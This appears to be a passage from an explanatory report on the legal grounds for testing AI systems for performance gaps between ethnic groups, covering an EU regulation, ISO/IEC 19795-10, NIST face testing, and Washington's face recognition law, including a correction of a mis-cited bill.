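Measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, which European law protects as sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. The company buying captions could therefore have a legal basis for testing them by ethnic group.

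The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) covers how to estimate and report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. It concerns recognising people, so it does not cover speech transcription or deepfake detection. Its published scope does not mention degraded images, though a tester could apply its methods to them. NIST's face tests had long included image noise and had covered demographic effects since 2019, and Dooley and colleagues asked NIST to test the two together.

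In the United States, 15 states had laws on police use of face recognition by early 2025, according to Cuellar and colleagues, and courts were beginning to require disclosure when the police had used it. Dooley and colleagues quote a rule on the duties of a "processor" from Washington's "State Bill 6281", which they mistakenly call recently enacted. Senate Bill 6281 was a broad privacy bill that failed in 2020. The face recognition law that Washington enacted that year is Senate Bill 6280, which covers state and local agencies.

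The law that did pass is similar. Vendors must allow independent tests for unfair performance differences between groups and must plan how to reduce any material ones. Agencies must also test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. Those conditions may well include poor light and blur, so Washington comes close to requiring a robustness test by group. But the duty to test in operational conditions is separate from the rules on group differences, and the law does not define how large a "material" difference is. A buyer who wants results for each group in noise or blur should write that into the contract, along with the severity of the noise or blur and the largest acceptable gap between groups.
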